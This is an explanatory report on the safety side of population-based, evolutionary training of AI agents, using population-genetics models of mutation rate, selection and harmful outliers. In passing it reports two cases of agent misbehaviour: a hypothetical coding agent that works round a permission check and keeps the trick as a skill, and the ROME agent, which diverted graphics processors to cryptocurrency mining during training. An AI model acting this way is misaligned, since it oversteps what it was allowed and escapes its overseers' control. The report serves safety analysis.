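# Population diversity as a safety setting in selection-based training of AI agents

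## What selection-based training is and why its outliers matter

Selection-based training improves AI agents through a process similar to breeding. Developers keep several versions of an agent at once, score every version on a set of tasks, copy the versions that score well, drop some that score badly, and make small changes to the copies before the next round. An agent here is a program that takes actions as well as giving answers, for example by running code, calling other software, browsing the web or steering a robot. Most current agents are built around a large language model. The versions competing at one time are called the population, and they are ranked by their score, which biologists and many computer scientists call fitness.

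Selection-based training needs variety because selection can only choose among differences that already exist. But the changes that supply this variety are not guaranteed to be safe, and occasionally one may produce an agent that does something harmful that nobody foresaw. Three training settings (mutation rate, population size and selection intensity) govern how varied the population stays, so they affect both how well the agents adapt and how likely such an accident is. Researchers have often measured the effect on adaptation but rarely the effect on accidents, so most arguments about accidents rest on population genetics or mathematical models.

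### The loop

Eight agents might score 44, 50, 56, 58, 60, 64, 70 and 78 out of 100. The training program deletes the two worst and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the two best, one of each. The other six stay unchanged. All eight then attempt a new batch of tasks and are ranked again on their new scores. An altered copy that does worse than its parent will probably be deleted in a later round, while one that does better will leave copies of its own. Any change to a copy counts as a mutation, whatever its source.

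In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with eight language-model learners on puzzles, mathematics and tool-use tasks. Their program checks the bottom quarter of the learners, two of the eight. If one of them trails far behind the best learner, the program replaces its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output) with those of a stronger learner. If it trails by less, it keeps its weights and the program changes its training settings, such as the learning rate. Between these interventions, every learner trains independently.

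A copy can inherit more than weights. In Xu and colleagues' system, it also inherits training settings, partly mixed with those of the learner it replaces. Other developers leave the weights unchanged and evolve prompts, the written instructions that steer a model, or the code around the model that connects it to its tools. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) discusses but does not test the possibility that a copy could inherit a body of training text, and mutations would change that text.

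Inheritance matters because it can make a single failure last. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two coding agents find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't retain it. The other stores it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work, and a model trained on that work may learn it too.

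Gradient training, the usual way to train a neural network, estimates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error or raise the expected reward, then moves all the weights a small step that way. These estimates are noisy, but they guide every update. Mutations, in contrast, are usually random, and only the next round of scoring shows whether they helped.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) describes two processes. Within each agent, training adjusts the weights along the downward slope of a loss function, which measures error. Between agents, the program picks agent i for copying with probability exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ), where F is the score, so an agent one unit ahead of another is about 2.7 times as likely to be copied. The copy's training settings h then become h + σξ, where ξ is a random draw from a normal distribution and σ is the strength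 of mutation. Neither copying nor mutation uses the slope of F, so the score can be something that has no slope, such as a count of tests passed.

Many systems blur the contrast between selection and learning. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes plain selection among fixed behaviours from selection in which offspring also inherit what their parents have learned, as happens when a program copies weights partway through gradient training. It also describes agent-directed evolution, in which an agent generates variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best. The changes a language model makes to its own code are purposeful rather than random, but they still have to be tested to find out whether they help.

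### Three settings

The mutation rate is how often, or how strongly, the program changes the copies. Raising it adds more new variants to the population but also damages more copies of good agents. Above a limit called the error threshold, selection can no longer keep the best variant in the population.

Population size is the number of agents that compete at one time. A larger population lets more variants exist side by side and makes their survival depend less on luck, but it also costs more. Each of Xu and colleagues' learners occupied four high-end graphics processors, and a population of eight used a nominal 2,112 processor-hours on most of their benchmarks.

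Selection intensity measures how strongly copying favors high-scoring agents. It is the difference between the parents' average score and the population's average score, in standard deviations. The eight agents above have an average score of 60, with a standard deviation of about 10.1. The parents' average, which counts each agent once for every member of the next round that descends from it, is 66.75, so the selection intensity is about 0.67. If the two best agents filled all eight places, the parents would average 74 and the intensity would be about 1.39. Higher selection intensity spreads the best-scoring variants faster and removes the others sooner.

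### Diversity of make-up and diversity of behaviour

A population can be diverse in what its members are made of (their weights, settings, prompts or code) or in what they do. The two are only loosely linked, as Hintze's experiments show. Hintze built small language models that reproduce by writing out a program, 1,791 bytes long in the simplest case, which then trains the next model. Over three generations, with 20 offspring in each, 43 of the 60 programs were exact copies. The other 17 contained errors, all of them fatal. In one, a few wrong characters in a file name kept the surrounding system from finding the finished model, which ended the line.

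Hintze then added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that the computer copies but never executes. This time a mutant survived. An error had changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it. The mutant's code differed from its parent's, but it behaved exactly the same way. Program code is an extreme case, since nearly any change to a working line breaks it, but for agents in general, counting the differences between their weights or prompts doesn't measure how differently they will act. Two agents with almost the same weights or prompts may also act very differently.

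### Outliers, and two questions about them

An outlier is a member of the population whose behaviour is far from typical. It may be harmless, or even the breakthrough the developers hoped for. A tail is a rare, extreme end of the distribution of behaviour, and the harmful tail is the one that matters for safety.

An outlier can turn up in a population whose typical member is fine, which makes outliers a different problem from a badly chosen score. Lo and Zhao prove, within their model, that when the evaluation rewards the wrong thing, generating more variants only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour. The typical agent then goes wrong, and a check of almost any member could reveal the problem.

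Agents can also differ in safety without deliberate mutation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from Meta's Llama family five times on the same harmless instruction data with the same parameters. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training, and then gave the models 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, the model from one seed fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests and the model from another fulfilled 82 per cent. Part of that gap comes from randomness in how the models word their answers, and the study involved no selection. Still, a population of supposedly identical copies may already vary somewhat in safety, even if nobody intended it to.

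People often confuse how bad the worst member gets at any point during training with how bad the deployed agent is. The two can differ widely. Suppose that every alteration has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a dangerous fault, that copies inherit the fault, and that it doesn't affect the score. Fifty rounds of the eight-agent loop produce a hundred altered copies, so the chance that the fault appears somewhere is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An agent alive at the end has only about a dozen alterations in its line of descent, because a quarter of the population changes in each round, so its chance of carrying the fault is about 11 per cent. Selection would increase that chance if the fault raised the score and reduce it if the fault lowered the score, but even in the second case the chance of the fault appearing during training would stay the same.

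Safety during training matters because agents in training can affect real systems. *Let It Flow* (2025), written by the developers of the language-model agent ROME, reports that during reinforcement learning (training by reward) the agent diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Security monitoring detected this first; the training curves had not revealed it. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation". *The Missing Half* (2026), a study of safety risks during training, notes that several open-source projects for training coding agents lack a sandbox, a basic precaution that isolates a program from other systems. ROME's training did not involve a population, but training a population would put more distinct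 agents in the same position.

An average score is not enough to answer either question. Suppose seven of eight agents each delete a user's files without permission in one task out of a thousand, and the eighth does so in one task out of ten. The average rate is about 1.3 per cent, the same as if all eight agents did so in 1.3 per cent of tasks. But the worst agent in the mixed group deletes files more than seven times as often as any agent in the uniform group. If the developers deploy one of the other seven, the product will delete files about one-thirteenth as often as the average suggests.

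Real training runs show the same kind of spread. Xu and colleagues started eight learners from badly chosen settings and trained them independently, with no copying. Over the last fifth of the run, their mean accuracy on test puzzles was 40.87 per cent, but the learner ranked highest on the validation tasks reached 45.86 and the one ranked lowest only 26.70. When learners from the same poor start trained with selection and mutation, the mean was 76.40 and the highest- and lowest-ranked learners were within a point of each other. Selection had made the learners more alike in the quantity it selected for. Puzzle accuracy doesn't show whether they were also alike in other ways, such as their respect for permissions.

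Theory has a similar gap. Borghi and colleagues prove that the population's mean settings approach the best ones at an exponential rate if selection is strong enough and there is a single best choice. Their theorem concerns the mean of a very large population, which can converge while a few members remain far from it.

Averaging over a single agent's outputs also hides the extreme ones. Fraser and colleagues rated a fine-tuned Mistral model's answers to requests for hate speech. The mean toxicity was fairly low, around 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some answers were highly toxic.

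### An early statement of the concern

The worry predates language-model agents. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) examined how five standard AI safety problems arise in evolutionary training. The most relevant here is safe exploration, which means learning without taking catastrophic actions along the way. A correct score does not solve this problem, because a cleaning robot that loses points for breaking a vase must still break one before it can learn from the penalty. Evolution adds another difficulty, because a mutated copy of a safe controller may not be safe. Lehman noted that in some robotics tasks most mutations lead to degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour.

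Lehman also explained why there was so little evidence. Experimenters built simple simulated worlds where a robot had nothing to break, and they seldom thought it worth publishing when a real robot damaged itself. One proposed remedy was to tune the mutations so that safe parents would be more likely to have safe offspring. Lehman left open whether methods that do not follow a gradient bring different kinds of safety problems. The paper's examples are evolved robot controllers, and it includes no experiments on the kind of agent that developers train today.

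The debate has since moved to what some biologists call evolvable AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find it especially useful to distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control reproduction, from open "ecosystem" settings. Selection-based training is a breeder setting. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, summarises the case for concern even in breeder settings: farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select for cognitive ability, which may erode it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry has objected that such warnings overstate how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime.

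That objection applies most strongly to the ecosystem scenario. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that controlled breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex agents by their behaviour, which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. They argue this without data, but a simple calculation illustrates the difficulty. If a fault appears independently in one task out of ten thousand, a test of a thousand tasks will miss it about nine times in ten.

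## Why a population needs variation and what the variation costs

Eight identical copies of one well-tested agent would give selection nothing to choose between, though a developer might prefer them because tests so easily miss rare faults. Two results from evolutionary biology quantify how selection depends on variation. The Price equation gives the gain from a single round of selection, and the moving-optimum model describes a population whose environment keeps changing. Biologists derived both for living things, but the algebra also holds for programs that a training system copies and alters.

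### The gain from one round

The equation that the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 splits the change in a population's average into two parts. One depends on which members leave copies, the other on how the copies differ from their parents. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, writes it as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any numerical trait, and w is the number of places that a member and its copies fill in the next round. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when members with higher z tend to fill more places. In the last term, Δz is the average difference in z between a parent and its successors, and E is the average over all parents.

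In the eight-agent loop described earlier, let z be the score. The two worst agents fill no places, the middle four fill one each and the two best fill two each, so the average number of places, w̄, is 1. The covariance is 6.75 points, the gap between the parents' average of 66.75 and the population's average of 60. If each of the two altered copies scores 10 points below its parent, the last term is −20/8, or −2.5, and the average rises by 6.75 − 2.5 = 4.25 points.

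Selection can raise the mean score only as far as members differ in score. If all eight agents had scored 60, the covariance would have been zero whichever ones the program copied, and only a lucky mutation could have raised the average. When the program copies by rank, as it does here, the gain equals the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the scores, so halving the standard deviation halves the gain. The gain falls faster when the program copies in proportion to score. Iacovacci shows that the selection term is then the variance divided by the mean, which for these eight agents is 102/60, or 1.7 points. Halving the standard deviation would cut it to about 0.4.

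The equation is an identity that accounts for one round and does not predict the next. Selection tends to use up the variation it depends on, so mutation has to renew it. Iacovacci's result also assumes that an agent's score stays the same between rounds, which fails if the tasks change.

### Following a moving target

An agent's environment changes as websites are redesigned, software is updated, and developers replace old training tasks with new ones. Michael Lynch and Russell Lande analysed a population in a changing environment in 1993, and Reinhard Bürger and Lynch extended the analysis in 1995. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the resulting moving-optimum model. Biologists still use the model. For example, *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* applies it to wild animals.

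Suppose the trait is how persistently an agent retries a failed request. Too little persistence leaves tasks unfinished, and too much wastes time or overloads a server. The best value shifts by k each round. An agent at distance d from the best value leaves copies in proportion to exp(−d²/2V), a bell curve with width V. The larger V is, the less a given distance reduces the number of copies. Trait values in the population are normally distributed with variance v, and copies inherit their parents' values.

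Multiplying the two bell curves shows that selection moves the population's mean a fraction v/(V + v) of the way towards the best value. A population that trails by a distance L therefore moves by Lv/(V + v) in one round. At first the gap is small, the population moves by less than k, and the gap widens. A wider gap makes selection stronger, until the population moves by exactly k each round. From then on it trails at a constant distance:

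L = k(V + v)/v

If k = 0.1 and V = 25, an agent 5 units from the best value leaves about 61 per cent as many copies as an agent at the best value. With a standard deviation of 1, the lag is 0.1 × 26/1 = 2.6. Doubling the standard deviation to 2 raises the variance to 4 and cuts the lag to 0.1 × 29/4, or about 0.73.

A wild population that falls too far behind a changing environment dies out. Kopp and Matuszewski think the fastest change a population can sustain is often about 0.1 standard deviations per generation or less. The narrower population in the example is at about that limit. A training program refills its population regardless of scores, so the agents would survive, but they would stay worse at their tasks than they could be.

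### What the extra variation costs

The wider population follows the environment better, but it has far more outliers. About 1 in 80 members lies more than 5 units from the mean when the standard deviation is 2, compared with about 6 in 10 million when it is 1, a roughly 20,000-fold difference. In a run of eight agents over 50 rounds, the wider population would contain about five such outliers on average, counting an agent again in each round it survives. The narrower population would almost certainly contain none.

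These tail figures are this report's own calculation and assume a normal distribution. They indicate a risk of harm only if behavior that far out in the tail is harmful, for example if an agent is so persistent that it knocks a server offline.

Sometimes agents are dangerous because they are out of date, for instance when they keep using a command whose effect has changed. The risk then depends on their distance from the current best value, so the lag itself puts agents at risk. About 1 in 120 members of the narrower population are more than 5 units from the best value, against about 1 in 54 in the wider one, so the extra variation adds much less risk in this case. Too little variation can even be more dangerous than too much. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the lag would be 10.1, and nearly every member would be more than 5 units out of date.

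Keeping the variance low would give a developer much less protection against outliers if the population had heavier tails than a normal distribution. In a Laplace distribution, for example, about 1 member in 1,200 lies more than 5 units from the mean when the standard deviation is 1, and about 1 in 34 when it is 2. Both proportions are higher than in a normal distribution, but doubling the standard deviation multiplies the proportion of outliers by about 34 instead of 20,000.

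A population's traits may not follow a normal curve. Kopp and Matuszewski report that a moving optimum skews the distribution, with unfit members trailing behind. Garnier, Cotto and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptation to a changing environment*, calculated the whole distribution without assuming its shape. In their model of asexual populations, where each offspring has one parent, populations tended to adapt better when the distribution of mutation effects had heavier tails, especially when the environment changed fast. A developer who chose mutations only for their effect on the score might therefore pick the kind that produces more extreme agents.

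### How much variation is best for the score

Variation causes some loss even if no outlier is harmful, because it puts many members at some distance from the best value. The average squared distance is v + L², where v is the variance and L is the distance between the population's mean and the best value. Biologists call the loss from v the standing load and the loss from L² the lag load. More variance increases the standing load and reduces the lag load.

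When V is much larger than v, the lag is close to kV/v. *Stability and response of polygenic traits to stabilizing selection and mutation* (2014) gives the same approximation in different symbols and credits it to Lynch and Lande. The total is then roughly v + k²V²/v². Its slope with respect to v is 1 − 2k²V²/v³, which is zero at

v = (2k²V²)^(1/3)

For the example this gives a variance of 2.3. The exact formula for the lag gives 2.4, or a standard deviation of about 1.55.

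| Standard deviation | Lag | Average squared distance from the best value | More than 5 units from the mean (normal) | More than 5 units from the mean (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 7.76 | 6 in 10 million | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1.25 | 1.70 | 4.45 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |
| 1.55 | 1.14 | 3.70 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 96 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 4.53 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 34 |

Standard deviations of 1.25 and 2 score almost equally well on average squared distance, so a developer who tuned the variation by average performance alone could hardly tell them apart. But under the normal curve, the second produces about 200 times as many outliers. If outliers may be dangerous, it is safer to set the variation somewhat below the optimum, because the first reductions lower performance only slightly and remove most of the outliers.

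The best variance shrinks toward zero as the environment slows, because k is in the numerator. If the environment moved a thousand times more slowly, the best variance would be a hundred times smaller. If it stopped, variation would only lower the average, provided the population had already reached the single best value. Early in training, the agents are still far from that value, and a real task may have better strategies that no agent has found yet, so variation can be useful even in a fixed environment.

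Roques, Patout and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments*, found the same cube-root rule in a model where mutation and selection together determine the variance. With the selection width set to 1, the long-run loss is μn/2 + c²/(2μ²), where μ combines the frequency and size of mutations, n is the number of traits and c is the speed of the optimum. The loss is smallest at μ = (2c²/n)^(1/3). Simulations of 10,000 individuals agreed well with the formula for the mean. An agent with eight traits to keep right, only one of which needs to change, therefore does best with half the mutation strength of an agent with one trait. This suggests caution in mutating agents that have many behaviours to preserve, although the model assumes that mutations affect all traits equally, and real mutations may not.

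Developers can't set the variance directly, since it results from all three training settings. In nature, a changing environment can help supply it. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* notes that sustained movement of the optimum can keep variation well above its level in a stable environment. But Kopp and Matuszewski report that this increase is almost absent in asexual populations. Most selection-based training resembles those populations, so mutations have to supply the variation.

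Removing every unusual agent would cut off the tail of the distribution, but it would also remove some of the ancestors of the future population. Hall, Forien and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure of the fittest* that asexual populations of limited size depend on a few members at the leading edge. If the environment changes too fast, the population loses the best trait value altogether, and its performance drops well below what the classical theory predicts. In simulations, this happened even when the population was fairly large. A filter for dangerous agents would therefore have to distinguish them from agents that are merely ahead of the rest.

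### An experiment with two swarms of models

In *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, Kruijssen (2026) tested whether variation helps after sudden changes. Two swarms of models had to predict a number from three inputs. The true rule had four coefficients (a constant and one weight per input) and changed abruptly at 88 unpredictable moments in 1,000 rounds. One swarm had 32 linear regression models that refitted their coefficients to all past data every round. The other had copies of the same 32 models with random errors added to their coefficients. Each copy picked up a new error about once every ten rounds and kept all its old ones.

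Kruijssen also proved a theorem about such swarms. It assumes that the jumps are unpredictable, that the mutations are independent of them, and that a mutated model has some chance, however small, of landing near any given set of coefficients. Right after a jump, the best member of a swarm containing the original model and some mutated copies has a lower expected excess error (error beyond that of the ideal model) than the original alone. This excess falls to zero as the number of copies grows without limit, because if one copy has probability p of landing close to the new rule, the chance that at least one of N copies does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows.

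In the experiment, the best mutated model beat the best unmutated one at 70 of the 88 jumps (about 80 per cent). But the mutated swarm had the higher average error (on a logarithmic scale) in 88 per cent of all rounds, so the typical mutated model did worse.

Choosing the most accurate model after the errors are known overstates the benefit of mutation. The target numbers contained random noise, and 32 widely scattered guesses are more likely to include one that is right by luck. The best mutated model had an error below the noise level at 69 per cent of the jumps, compared with 35 per cent for the best unmutated model, although no model can achieve such a low error on average. The pooled predictions are better evidence because they weighted each model by its past accuracy, without using hindsight. The mutated swarm's pooled prediction was also more accurate, though by a smaller margin.

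Mutation helped most when the mutated coefficients drifted about as fast as the true ones. Much faster drift did harm, but slower drift only reduced the benefit. In the moving-optimum model, too little variation does harm. The results differ because Kruijssen's models also learned from new data in every round and did not rely on selection to keep up. Agents that use gradient training between rounds of selection may also need less variation than the moving-optimum model suggests.

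The experiment doesn't closely resemble the training of real agents. Nobody deleted the bad models or copied the good ones, so errors kept accumulating. By the last round, a typical coefficient was off by about 0.5, five times the size of a typical jump. The models were also tiny. Kruijssen points out that the number of models needed to cover the possibilities could grow exponentially with the number of coefficients, and a language model has billions of them.

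The experiment measured prediction error, not safety. The models took no actions, so a bad guess could at worst make the pooled prediction less accurate. The theorem assumes that a mutated model can land near any set of coefficients. For agents that do act, that includes harmful sets, and the chance that at least one of N copies lands near one approaches certainty as N grows.

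## Mutation rate and the error threshold

Unlike Kruijssen's mutated swarm, a population in selection-based training can keep its good variants even as damaging mutations keep arising, because the program removes agents that score badly. This works only up to a certain mutation rate. The chemist Manfred Eigen described the limit, now called the error threshold, in a 1971 paper on the evolution of self-copying molecules.

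The error threshold limits how much variety a developer can add by raising the mutation rate. Staying below it does not prevent dangerous variants, which can appear at any rate above zero.

### Eigen's threshold

Eigen's model describes a population of molecules, each a string of L sites. One sequence, the master sequence, copies itself s times as fast as the others, which all copy at the same rate. Biologists call this a single-peak landscape because they picture every possible variant as a point on a map, with its fitness as the height of the ground.

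Each site has a probability u of coming out wrong in a copy, so a copy is exact with probability (1 − u)ᴸ. In the time an ordinary sequence makes one copy, the master makes s copies, of which s(1 − u)ᴸ are exact on average. The flawed copies join the ordinary sequences. Ordinary sequences make errors too, but these nearly always produce another ordinary sequence, so the group as a whole loses almost nothing. The master therefore persists only if

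s(1 − u)ᴸ > 1

When u is small, (1 − u)ᴸ is close to exp(−uL), and the condition becomes

uL < ln s

The product uL is the average number of errors per copy. For a molecule of 1,000 sites whose master copies itself twice as fast as the rest, ln 2 is 0.69, so u must stay below 0.00069, or about one error in 1,440 sites. If the master is ten times as fast, ln 10 is 2.30 and the limit rises to 0.0023, or one error in 435 sites. The tolerable error rate therefore rises only 3.3 times when the master's advantage becomes five times larger, but it falls to a tenth when the molecule becomes ten times longer.

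Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, derive the same limit from equations for the growth of the two groups. Their equations also give the master's long-run share of the population, which in the notation used here is [s(1 − u)ᴸ − 1]/(s − 1). For 1,000 sites the shares are:

| Error rate per site | Errors per copy | Master's share if s = 2 | Master's share if s = 10 |
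|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 81% | 89% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 21% | 56% |
| 0.0006 | 0.6 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.0007 | 0.7 | 0 | 44% |
| 0.002 | 2 | 0 | 4% |
| 0.0024 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

At an error rate of 0.0007, a master with s = 2 still copies itself twice as fast as its rivals, but it disappears because slightly fewer than half of its copies are exact. The population then drifts more or less at random through the possible sequences, and the master's information is lost.

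### The rule for a training population

Agents in training don't copy themselves at their own speed. The program ranks them and chooses the parents. Suppose the top 1/a of the population supplies the whole next round, so that each parent leaves a copies on average, and suppose the program alters every copy. If harmful changes strike independently, with an average of U per copy, then a share exp(−U) of the copies escapes harm. A good variant persists if a × exp(−U) is above 1, which means

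U < ln a

The limit is 0.69 harmful changes per copy if the top half of agents reproduces, 1.39 for the top quarter and 2.30 for the top tenth. At 1.39, a quarter of the copies are unharmed, just enough to fill the parents' places in the next round. At a higher rate, damaged agents take some of those places, their copies pick up further damage, and the original variant becomes rarer.

Only harmful changes count towards U, so the rule allows mutating a model with billions of weights, provided that most small changes to a weight make no difference. But it is hard to say what counts as one change when a mutation adds a little noise to every weight, or when a language model rewrites an agent's code. A more general form of the rule, which doesn't require counting changes, is that the share of copies at least as good as their parents must be larger than 1/a. If the top quarter supplies all the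 offspring, for example, more than a quarter of the copies must be no worse than their parents. A developer can estimate this share by scoring a batch of altered copies alongside their parents.

Computer scientists have looked for the threshold in genetic algorithms, programs that evolve strings of digits towards a high score. Ochoa (2006), in *Error thresholds in genetic algorithms*, used such a program instead of Eigen's equations and also found thresholds, which depended mainly on selection pressure and string length, as the formulas suggest. Ochoa, Harvey and Buxton, in *Optimal Mutation Rates and Selection Pressure in Genetic Algorithms*, found thresholds on a simple test problem and comparable behaviour in a real industrial one.

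Eigen's equations assume an infinite population. Martin Nowak and Peter Schuster analysed finite populations in 1989, and Ochoa and Harvey, in *Recombination and Error Thresholds in Finite Populations*, later used genetic algorithms to reproduce results that others had derived for infinite ones. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, a 2005 review by the biologist Claus Wilke, the position of the threshold depends only weakly on population size. But in a population of eight, a variant with an expected share of 10 per cent would average less than one member, so chance would soon remove it even though the mutation rate is below the threshold.

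### What a lower rate costs

A rate just under the threshold is rarely the best choice. Suppose that improvements are rare and that their frequency is proportional to the mutation rate. The probability that a copy is useful, meaning that it has an improvement and no harmful change, is then proportional to U × exp(−U), which is highest at U = 1. If some changes are dangerous but do not affect the score, their frequency also rises in proportion to U, and selection does not remove them.

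| Harmful changes per copy (U) | Unharmed copies | Useful copies, compared with U = 1 | Dangerous changes, compared with U = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 78% | 53% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 82% | 50% |
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.39 | 25% | 94% | 139% |
| 2 | 14% | 74% | 200% |

Cutting the mutation rate from 1 to 0.5 halves the dangerous changes and reduces the number of useful copies by 18 per cent. Raising it above 1 gives fewer useful copies and more dangerous changes. If the top half of the population supplies the offspring, the error threshold is 0.69, so a rate of 1, which yields the most useful copies, would also destroy the gains from earlier rounds.

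These figures come from a simple model, not from measurements of agents. The model assumes that a single change is enough for an improvement. If an improvement needs two changes in the same copy, the number of useful copies is proportional to U² × exp(−U), and the best rate doubles to 2. A developer who wants such improvements would have a reason to accept a higher rate, which would also produce a greater number of dangerous changes.

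### When the threshold moves or disappears

Many training programs always keep the best agent unchanged, which programmers call elitism. The error threshold then no longer applies to that agent, because it is exempt from removal and errors in its copies can't displace it. The molecules in *Lethal Mutants and Truncated Selection Together Solve a Paradox of the Origin of Life* also survive being copied, but that doesn't protect them, because in models of this type a steady outflow removes good and bad molecules alike to keep the population size constant.

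The eight-agent loop described earlier gives similar protection because the altered copies replace only the two worst agents, though a good agent that draws an unlucky batch of tasks can still rank in the bottom two and be replaced. Elitism can preserve a good agent for deployment, but it doesn't make training itself safer. At 1.39 harmful changes per copy, three out of four altered copies are still damaged, and each acts in its environment before the program can delete it.

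Gradient training between rounds can repair some of the damage. Suppose it restores a share r of the damaged copies to their parents' level before the program scores them. The share of sound copies is then exp(−U) + r(1 − exp(−U)). With the top quarter as parents, repairing one damaged copy in ten raises the limit on U from 1.39 to 1.79. If training repairs at least a quarter of them, there is no limit, because enough sound copies remain at any mutation rate. However, gradient training repairs only what its loss or reward covers, so a broken safeguard that affects neither could stay broken.

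The threshold also depends on the landscape, and the single-peak landscape resembles few real problems. *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* (Takeuchi and Hogeweg, 2007) studied strings of 50 sites in which each error slowed copying by 1 per cent. As the error rate rose, the population moved away from the best sequence smoothly, with no sharp threshold, although selection became ineffective long before copying was completely random. When 95 per cent of the possible mutants were made lethal, a sharp threshold appeared.

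This result contradicted Wilke's review, which argued that a landscape with lethal mutants cannot have an error threshold. Wilke relied on a proof by Wagner and Krall about variants arranged in a chain, each able to mutate only into its neighbours. Takeuchi and Hogeweg allowed several sites to change at once, which is closer to how genomes mutate and how training programs alter agents. They confirmed the result in simulations of about 100,000 individuals. At an error rate of 0.025 per site, or 1.25 errors per copy, the population's line of descent switched at random between two states, a sign that the population was near the threshold.

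Lethal mutants make the transition sharper but also move it to a higher error rate. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (2011) explains that a mutant type with many lethal variants competes less well, so the best type can tolerate more errors. By the same reasoning, altered agents that crash at once should be less of a problem for selection than those that work almost as well as their parents. They are probably also less of a safety problem, because they stop running before they can do much.

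Crashes become a problem when they are common enough that a small population may have no working agents left. If every harmful change were fatal and the program replaced all eight agents with altered copies at U = 1.39, the chance of all eight crashing would be 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent, in each round.

Other landscapes have no single threshold. In *Consensus Sequence Plots and Error Thresholds*, Ochoa found thresholds in genetic algorithms on only some of the landscapes tested. Solé and De Domenico note that where there are many peaks, a population under heavy mutation may move from one peak to another without losing everything. The shape of the landscape affects how much warning a developer gets. A developer who raises the mutation rate in small steps would notice a gradual decline in scores and could lower it again, but might cross a sharp threshold in a single step.

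### Survival of the flattest

Even below the threshold, a high mutation rate changes which agents win. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Wilke, Wang and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying computer programs, each pair from a different ancestor. One population in each pair had four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the dominant program from the lower-rate population copied itself much faster than the one from the higher-rate population, but the slower program won when the two competed at a high enough mutation rate.

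The researchers called this "survival of the flattest". Caltech's announcement of the work described the faster programs as standing on a high, narrow peak and the slower ones on a lower, broader one. A mutation easily knocks a program off a narrow peak, but on a broad peak most mutants do nearly as well as their parent, so the group as a whole can leave more descendants.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) includes a calculation of this effect for bell-shaped peaks. Let an agent at distance d from a peak of height H have the score H × exp(−d²/2V), where V is again the width, and let the program copy agents in proportion to score. Selection narrows the spread of the population each round, and mutations with standard deviation σ widen it again. For one trait, the two effects balance when the variance is

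v = [σ² + √(σ⁴ + 4σ²V)]/2

and the average score is then H × √(V/(V + v)). The table compares a narrow peak of height 10 (V = 1) with a broad one of height 8 (V = 25).

| Mutation strength σ | Average score on the narrow peak | Average score on the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

The broad peak wins once σ exceeds about 0.57. This threshold is lower if the agent has more traits to keep right, because each trait multiplies the loss. With six traits, the broad peak already wins at σ = 0.1. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) reports similar results for populations that change continuously. Only the height of the peak matters when there is no mutation, but with enough mutation, a population on a very high but sharp peak can die out.

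A moderately high mutation rate could therefore benefit safety. It favours agents whose altered copies still work, which is close to Lehman's proposal to make safe parents more likely to have safe offspring. But this robustness extends only to what the score measures, so a mutant can keep its parent's score and still behave very differently in situations that the tasks never cover.

### Rates that are too low

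*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) varied the mutation rate in a simulated world where agents have no score. Each agent is a small neural network with about 22,000 weights. It has to find water, energy and building material, and it can copy itself once it has gathered enough. Every birth adds random noise to the weights, and the mutation rate is the standard deviation of that noise.

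The experiment started with 2,048 agents on a 256 by 256 grid and ran for up to two million steps, with four runs at each mutation rate. The researchers watched for extinction and for one new behaviour, long trips inland from the shore to collect resources. At rates between 0.006 and about 0.079, the behaviour emerged in at least three of the four runs. At 0.003, the agents failed to develop new behaviour and populations went extinct. At 0.3, populations consistently went extinct without making the inland trips.

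The range of mutation rates that worked was fairly wide, with the highest about 13 times the lowest. The edges of the range are uncertain, because an event with a 50 per cent chance will happen in all four of four runs about 6 per cent of the time. The lower edge may also depend partly on how the computer stored the weights. Bejjani and colleagues used low-precision numbers to save memory and found that this required a higher mutation rate, presumably because rounding can erase small changes.

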